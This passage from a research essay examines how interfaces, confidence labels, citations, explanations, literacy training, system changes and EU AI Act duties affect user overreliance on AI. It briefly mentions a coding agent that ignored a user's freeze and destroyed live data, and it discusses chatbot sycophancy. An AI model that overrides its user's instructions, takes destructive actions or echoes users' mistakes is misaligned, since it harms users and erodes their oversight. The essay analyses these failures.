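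The Benavides jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, so it did not choose between these views. A division like this suits cases where both sides could have prevented the harm, but the percentages do not measure how much each cause contributed. The crash probably would not have happened if McGee had not searched for his phone, and it might also have been avoided if the car had required him to pay attention.

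Deciding who should pay is also separate from deciding what to change. Lemkin arguably should have kept a backup and stopped using an agent that had already ignored him. But once Replit keeps live data out of the agent's reach, the next customer is safe from the same accident even if they also believe that a freeze prevents the agent from making changes, whereas Meta's notice protects only the people who read it.

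## Tests of interfaces, training and disclosure rules meant to correct users

When users misunderstand a product, the company can change what they see, teach them how it works, or change the product so that the false belief does no harm. Meta took the first approach with its notice, and Replit took the third. Most of the experiments test one of the first two.

Such a remedy can easily look better than it is. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it helps and also not following it when it doesn't. A warning that makes people reject every answer would eliminate overreliance and make the AI useless. A fairer measure is how well people tell good advice from bad:

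selectivity = share of right advice accepted − share of wrong advice accepted

Users who accept all of the AI's outputs or none of them score zero. A user who knows exactly when the AI is right or wrong scores 100 percentage points.

### A button for checking

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026) tested whether a conversational manner makes people believe false statements and whether a checking tool helps. The 477 participants were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a prompt from a list and received an answer containing false information, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

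The assistant was either more or less conversational. It also came with one of four verification options: none, a small icon warning of possible errors, a button people had to press to continue, or an optional button. There were eight versions, with about 60 people in each.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more, even though it was wrong. Liao and Sundar found that its conversational manner weakened the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The icon did not restore people's scepticism. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and that nearly half of those who had the choice pressed it.

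Initial doubt can't explain an effect among people who had to press the button, although those who chose to press it may have been more doubtful to begin with. A more serious limitation is that every answer was false, so a button that made people doubt everything would have done just as well. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tool helped people tell false answers from true ones.

An optional tool also doesn't help people who ignore it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, and that the decision depended on the user's characteristics. A compulsory button would reach everyone, but people who see it on every answer may start pressing it without thinking, as many users of coding agents seem to do with permission prompts.

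### Confidence labels and sources

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to one question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots showed source icons, a high or low confidence rating, or sources along with confident or doubtful wording, while others had none of these.

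People who saw some sign of confidence gave high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Their average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The confidence label and the answer's correctness therefore had about the same small effect on ratings. A wrong answer labeled high-confidence would have seemed roughly as accurate as a right answer labeled low-confidence.

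The experiment shows that an unreliable label can mislead people slightly. Because the researchers gave high and low ratings to right and wrong answers alike, it doesn't show how much a reliable label would help. Participants were more sceptical about the drug dose than about the other topics, whichever indicator they saw.

Confidence indicators meant to correct users' mental models can create new misunderstandings. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, they found disagreement about what "confidence" means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the proportion of the answer that was right or that matched its source. If an answer with ten statements is rated 85%, the first reading suggests that it is probably fine, while the second suggests that one or two of the statements are false. One participant thought high confidence meant that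 the AI had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

Citations give users a way to check an answer, but they also make it look better supported. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 736 answers doctors gave to medical questions on their own with those they gave after seeing a language model's advice. When doctors had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. But when doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

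With citations, doctors gave 43 more right answers per 100 disagreements in which the AI was right, and 57 fewer per 100 in which the doctor was right. At those rates, citations increase the total number of right answers only if the AI is right in more than 57% of these disagreements. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not have caused the whole change.

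Showing uncertainty in more detail can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect errors. Another display, which showed uncertainty about relations within the answer, led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they used the display in place of outside evidence.

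*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Its 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated numbers from images. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each measure reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but the measures generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision about whether to rely on the AI.

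### Explanations of individual results

Researchers in explainable AI try to show users why a system produced an output, for example by highlighting the part of a scan that led to a diagnosis. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments on such explanations. Many found that explanations increased trust, and most that measured acceptance found that people accepted more of the AI's advice. The few that measured whether people caught the AI's mistakes had mixed results.

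In some studies, explanations improved people's overall performance but made them worse at spotting errors. In one cited experiment, too much information kept people from noticing a model's errors even when they could predict what it would do. Similarly, in Rismani and colleagues' study of instructional videos, people who understood the writing assistant better let more mistakes through.

Counterfactual explanations did better. They state what change in the input would produce a different result, such as "the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant earned £3,000 more". In one study the review cites, they reduced overreliance among both experts and laypeople, possibly because they give the user a specific claim to judge. For example, if changing the applicant's postcode would reverse the decision, a loan officer has reason to suspect a mistake. But users need to know the subject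 to make such judgements, and another cited study found that explanations may not help people who lack that knowledge.

A rise in trust is poor evidence that an explanation works. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people performed only slightly better with AI advice and explanations than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Many of the experiments in Reinhard and colleagues' review used mock-ups instead of working AI, and the review found little research on language models or agents.

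### Lessons and warnings

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 Estonian high school students one of two texts. Both introduced ChatGPT, but one also explained how it predicts text, what its limits are and how to use it well, and took about four minutes to read. The students then worked on eight mathematics puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

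Students who read the longer text rejected almost twice as many right answers. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limits. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that looked trustworthy at first, so even after a general lesson, students could identify them only by doing the mathematics.

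In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the response and revising the prompt. Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and a comparison group of 40 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

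Pupils from the workshop were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. After a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. Their final scores were modestly higher.

The table compares selectivity in three of these studies. For the pupils, it shows how often they accepted good and poor prompts, not answers.

| Study and group | Accepted when good | Accepted when bad | Selectivity, in points |
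|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, advice without a citation | 34% | 8% | 26 |
| Doctors, advice with a citation | 77% | 65% | 12 |
| Estonian students, short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Estonian students, text on how ChatGPT works and fails | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| French pupils, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
| French pupils, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

Doctors shown citations accepted more of the AI's answers, whether correct or incorrect, and students given the text accepted fewer of both, but selectivity fell in both cases. Selectivity rose only with the workshop, and that increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The school assigned students by class instead of individually, and 27 who attended the workshop missed the test. The workshop was also far longer than the text, so the comparison can't show that practice made the difference.

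Telling people to be suspicious of an AI does not seem to work. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it.

A lesson can work better if it tells people when to be careful. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, randomly assigned Australian adults to see an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, a set of images on the same topic, or neither. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask higher-risk questions averaged 2.4 after the animation, 2.7 after the images and 3.1 with neither. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change, so the lesson did not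 simply discourage all use of ChatGPT. The trial did not measure what people went on to ask.

Training users can also improve the advice an AI gives them. Language models are prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. When participants had been trained to write prompts, the assistant copied their mistaken rankings less often and gave better advice, though some errors remained. Users can apply the same idea by asking for the AI's ranking before revealing their own.

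Researchers should not judge such lessons by how much people think they have learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who played the part of a language model being trained rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group rated theirs (55.2 compared with 51.4). But Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' self-ratings did not reliably predict how they used a chatbot or how well they did.

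### Whether knowledge protects people

4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…* (2026) argues that AI literacy has the wrong focus. The essay accepts that people need to know a chatbot is a mechanism, but argues that this knowledge won't prevent harmful attachment, because the problem is often what people want. Its example is Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the chatbot ELIZA and knew what it was, but asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

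The story shows that people can respond to a program socially while knowing what it is. It does not show that the secretary was mistaken about ELIZA, since someone may want privacy to write in a diary without thinking the diary listens. The experiment by Liao and Sundar suggests that a conversational manner also affects belief in facts. Yazan and colleagues found that a warm chatbot made people agree with more of its incorrect answers, which is more direct evidence of harmful reliance than most of the earlier experiments on human-like cues provide.

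One reply is that teaching users to check answers differs from teaching them facts. A user can enjoy a friendly chatbot and still look up the dose it recommends. The workshop gives this reply some support, although it did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources. The reply is much weaker for attachment. If someone stops seeing friends because a chatbot is easier company, checking its statements would not help, since they could all be true.

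### Changing the system

Changing the system can protect people who never learn anything about it. For example, Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. Players in Bansal and colleagues' study did better after updates that introduced no new mistakes.

A change like this can also lead users to believe something false about other products, as Docker's ignore file might. Changing the system is most useful when a company knows which mistake to prevent. For example, a company can keep an agent away from a live database, but it can't block every false sentence a chatbot might write.

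### What developers publish

Google's *People + AI Guidebook* advises product teams to find out which existing habits users will bring, state at first use what the product can't do, and explain the benefit instead of the technology. It also suggests letting people start with an action they can undo, and "re-boarding" them when a feature changes noticeably.

Much of the advice in the Guidebook's chapter fits the evidence, though the chapter doesn't test whether it works. Re-boarding would help users whose knowledge of the error boundary is out of date, and letting people undo actions means they can discover mistakes with little harm. But the Guidebook's template has a single blank for the product's "primary limitations", which suits a photo-tagging app better than a chatbot that people use for law, medicine and cooking.

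OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a published design model, because it describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says its October 2026 revision follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

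Guiding a model by values may be sensible, but users will find it harder to predict what the model will do from a value such as "care" than from a rule such as "ask before deleting a file." The document also describes how OpenAI intends a model to behave, and the model may behave differently.

Ordinary users probably see little of either document. The Guidebook is written for product teams, and nobody has to read the Model Spec before using ChatGPT. Even some of the people who told Brachman and colleagues that they wanted more detail never opened what was available. Publishing these documents still lets researchers and journalists compare a company's intentions with its product, but users benefit only if the main points appear in the interface.

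### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has four sets of duties that affect what people know about AI. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month.

| Duty | Whom it is meant to inform | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | Staff and others who operate AI for an organisation | 2 February 2025 |
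| Disclosure that a system is AI | People who interact with it, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Instructions for use | Organisations that use high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Human oversight | People who supervise high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws.

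The literacy rule, as adopted in 2024, required companies that supply or use AI to take measures to give their staff sufficient knowledge of it. It did not cover customers or require companies to test what staff had learned. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed softening the rule.

The rules for high-risk systems come closest to addressing the error boundary. Suppliers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could reduce its accuracy. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Most everyday chatbot uses are not high-risk, so most users will not benefit from these requirements.

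News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?* (2026) notes that AI providers must now tell people when they are talking to a machine. This disclosure protects people who might mistake a customer service bot for an employee, but few respondents in the Searchlight survey made that mistake. It also doesn't correct the much more common belief that a chatbot looks up its answers.

None of these duties expressly requires a company to test what users understood. A company could run such a test to show that its oversight measures work, but it could also rely on documents and design features. EU medicines law goes further and requires manufacturers to consult patients about the leaflet in the box. They usually do this by asking people to find a piece of information in it and explain it in their own words. A chatbot company could similarly ask new users whether the references a chatbot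 gives always exist, and what they would do before citing one. Chatbots change more often than leaflets, so the company would have to repeat the test after major updates.
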